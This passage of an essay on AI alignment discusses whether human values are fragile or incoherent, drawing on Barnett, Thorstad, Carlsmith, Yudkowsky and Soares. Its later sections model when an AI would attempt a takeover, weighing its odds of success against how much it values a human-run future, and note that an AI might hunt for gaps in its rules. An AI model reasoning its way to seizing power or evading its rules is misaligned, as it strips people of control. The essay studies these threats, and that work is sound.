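Language models have also changed the argument by making descriptions of human values easy to find. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to think it was hard both to specify a function that rates how good any outcome is by human standards and to get an AI to care about maximising it. Barnett thinks OpenAI's GPT-4 was evidence that the first problem is easier than MIRI had expected, because it could judge whether an outcome was good or bad nearly as reliably as an average person.

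In Barnett's rough summary, MIRI's researchers reply that the argument was always about getting an AI to care about what people want, since a superintelligence would obviously understand it but might do something else anyway. He quotes Soares, who has "long said" that most of the alignment problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and that much less of it is choosing what to point it at.

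Barnett agrees that an AI can know what humans value without caring about it, but he finds several places where MIRI's researchers also described specifying human values as a serious difficulty. In 2016, Soares wrote that human preferences are "complex, multi-faceted, and often contradictory", and that extracting them safely would not be easy. In a talk the following year, he compared the problem to Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.

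This matters for the counting argument because a language model may already contain a description of human values. Suppose a model trained on a great deal of human writing can predict what people would call good. Specifying the goal "do what people would call good" might then take only a short pointer to something the model has already learned, instead of 8,000 new bits. In effect, training has given the model a language in which human concepts have short descriptions.

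Many bad goals would have short pointers too. "Do what people will reward" might be about as short as "do what people would call good". So even if the AI has learned all about human values, we still need a reason to expect training to pick the right pointer. But there are far fewer short pointers than 8,000-bit strings, and training data can distinguish between a few candidates much more easily.

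It isn't obvious what the right pointer would point to. Barnett sets the standard at the judgement of ordinary humans, and says Yudkowsky's early essays did too. This makes incoherence less of a problem, because nobody has to decide which utility function is the true one. But people have no clear judgement, or conflicting ones, in just the cases a powerful optimiser would search. A function that agrees with the average person about theft and charity might be terrible to maximise, for the reasons Cross and colleagues' spikes illustrate. Barnett's evidence therefore bears on whether AIs can follow people's intentions in situations like today's, but not on whether anyone could safely leave a superintelligence to optimise a language model's rating of the universe.

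More recent evidence has similar limits. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what it would do as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research. This suggests that a simple instruction needn't lead to the disasters in older thought experiments, but the refusal may show only that the model could identify the right answer. Thorstad also admits that GPT-4o was far from the best model available. His stronger point is that training systems on text covering nearly all areas of human knowledge makes them less likely to misunderstand us than a simple game-playing agent is.

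Carlsmith gives a reason why understanding a value might lead a model to care about it. Natural selection could not make our ancestors care about their genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are before companies train them to be honest and helpful, so those concepts can shape what the models want. He also notes that researchers often find representations inside the models that people can recognise, though they may be more likely to notice these than other representations.

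When he wrote this in 2025, he thought the worst recorded AI behaviour mostly served understandable goals, such as being helpful or finishing a task. He hadn't seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. He also complained that people who treat each strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard rarely treat good behaviour as evidence that it's easy. Still, some of the private reasoning that researchers had published gave him the impression of a "strange, alien mind".

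### How precise do an AI's goals have to be?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's methods produce AIs with a mix of strange drives that lead to good behaviour in training but would lead a superintelligence to wipe us out. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers no theory that data could refute. In his reply to the book, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be alien but denies that this is enough for disaster.

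He thinks the book relies throughout on a hidden assumption that an AI's motivations have to be exactly right. He accepts this for what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one that wants exactly what we would want on reflection and that we could safely leave to optimise all the galaxies without ever correcting it. For the sake of argument, he grants that if an AI built for that role had slightly wrong long-term goals, it would create a world nearly worthless to us. But he thinks nobody should be trying to build a sovereign AI. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, which is roughly what Yudkowsky calls a corrigible AI.

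According to Carlsmith, an AI like this could get away with slightly wrong concepts because it uses them to classify actions, which is easier than searching for the best possible example of something. Telling whether a photograph shows a cat, for instance, is much easier than finding the most catlike image possible. Image classifiers make some mistakes we wouldn't, but they usually recognise a cat, even in a photograph unlike those in their training data. Similarly, an AI that checks whether an action is dishonest before taking it will usually get the same answer as we would, even if its concept of honesty is slightly odd. When its answer does differ, the result probably won't be an attempt to take over the world, just as two honest friends might disagree about some bizarre hypothetical lie and both still be trustworthy.

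The distinction matters even more if human values are indefinite. If reflection wouldn't lead people to one set of values, nobody could build a sovereign AI that wants exactly what we would want, because there would be nothing for it to match exactly. But someone with circular preferences about populations can still tell an AI not to resist being switched off, and can see whether it obeyed. People would have to agree about what counts as seizing power and whose instructions the AI should follow, but neither agreement requires a utility function.

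Carlsmith lists several ways this could fail. An AI with long-term goals has a reason to look for gaps in the rules, so if we forbid it to lie, it might find a way to take control without lying. He thinks this is a problem even for AIs with perfectly human rules. We would also have to give the rules the right weight. With too little, the AI will break them when enough is at stake, and with too much, it will be too cautious to be useful.

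Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to expect the rules to fail. They say today's AIs only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would be in such situations all the time because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but thinks developers might be able to avoid it. They could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious damage, then test it at its new level before giving it such an opportunity. He also thinks the important AIs for now are those of intermediate ability, which could help us make later ones safe.

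He asks for an argument that nobody has supplied. To show that corrigible AIs are as dangerous as sovereign ones with slightly wrong goals, you would have to show that slightly different rules of conduct, which lead to the same behaviour in training, will probably lead to a violent grab for power later. The argument would also have to be consistent with how well AIs have behaved in new situations so far. He still thinks relying on superintelligences with alien drives would be extremely dangerous, even if it might work.

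Part of the dispute may be about which mistake to expect. Carlsmith quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky explains that the book doesn't rely heavily on the fragility of value, because current methods are so bad that we're "not likely to get that kind of close miss", such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but forgets music. He expects an AI whose goals look about right in training but are maximized by something completely different.

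If he is right about this, the incoherence of human values matters much less. Judging an AI whose values left out music takes fine distinctions, and people might disagree about how much was missing. But hardly any admissible ranking, for any person, would favour a universe filled with something that happened to score well in training. The argument then relies on how badly training works, which researchers can investigate, rather than on the claim that getting an AI's values slightly wrong would be ruinous.

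### What fragility adds to the case for AI risk

People who accept the fragility thesis can disagree about whether it is meant to show how bad the future would be after an AI takeover or to help explain why an AI would attempt one. Human values play a different role in each case.

The most direct use of the fragility thesis is to judge what an AI does once it has control. The AI's values steer the future, and people's values are the standard for judging it. Even if people's values are incoherent, they are enough to show that an empty universe would be bad, but they may not be enough to show that an AI lost nearly everything of value by creating billions of happy people.

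Fragility isn't needed to explain why an AI would take over if doing so were easy. Suppose an AI gives its own ideal future a value of 1, a failed attempt to take over a value of 0, and a future run by humans a value of $h$. If its chance of success is $p$, it gains by trying whenever

$$p > h.$$

If an AI likes the human future enough that $h$ is 0.99, it will still try to take over when it is 99.9% likely to succeed, to get the last 1%. An AI that dislikes lying or hurting people would need a larger gain to make up for that, but if it had thousands of ways to take over, it could probably find one that didn't bother it much. Carlsmith thinks even an AI with perfect long-term values would take control here, since it could hardly expect a quarrelsome human civilisation to do as well.

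So this part of the case depends on the AI having long-term goals that more power would help it achieve, not on whether human values are coherent or whether the AI's values are close to ours. Some AIs might not have such goals. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might similarly care enough about leaving people in charge that it wouldn't take power even when it easily could.

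The fragility of value matters more when taking over is difficult. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 30% chance of success. If $h$ is 0.9, it does better by leaving us alone. If $h$ is 0.01, because our favourite future is nearly worthless by its standards, it has little to lose and will try. It would try even if its chances were only 2%.

In this case the roles are reversed, with human values steering the future and the AI's values as the standard for judging it. Values must be definite enough to optimise if they are to steer the future, so the coherence of human values matters in a way it didn't before. If people have contradictory wants, disagree with one another and share power, they may never push the future to an extreme. An AI whose values resemble ours might then find a good deal to like in it, for the same reason that moral theories agree about everyday life.

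This gives the AI less reason to fight us only if its values already resemble ours. For a paperclip maximiser, an ordinary, muddled human civilisation would be about as bad as one that optimised for bliss, since neither would contain many paperclips. Having many human factions wouldn't necessarily help. If each of them took some galaxies and optimised them for its own ideal, the AI would do well only if one of them had almost exactly its values. By the same arithmetic as before, 8 billion chances of such a match are worth about 33 bits.

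People could do more by giving the AI something it wants. Suppose it would get 90% of its possible satisfaction from a single galaxy, and we credibly promise it one. Its $h$ is now at least 0.9, and it has no reason to attempt a takeover unless it is at least 90% sure of winning. An AI might also need help from nine others that all want different things. If each of the ten expects a tenth of the universe, and values resources in proportion to their amount, then victory is worth 0.1 to each of them instead of 1. Even if such an AI were certain to win, it would not attempt a takeover if the human future were worth more to it than a tenth of its ideal.
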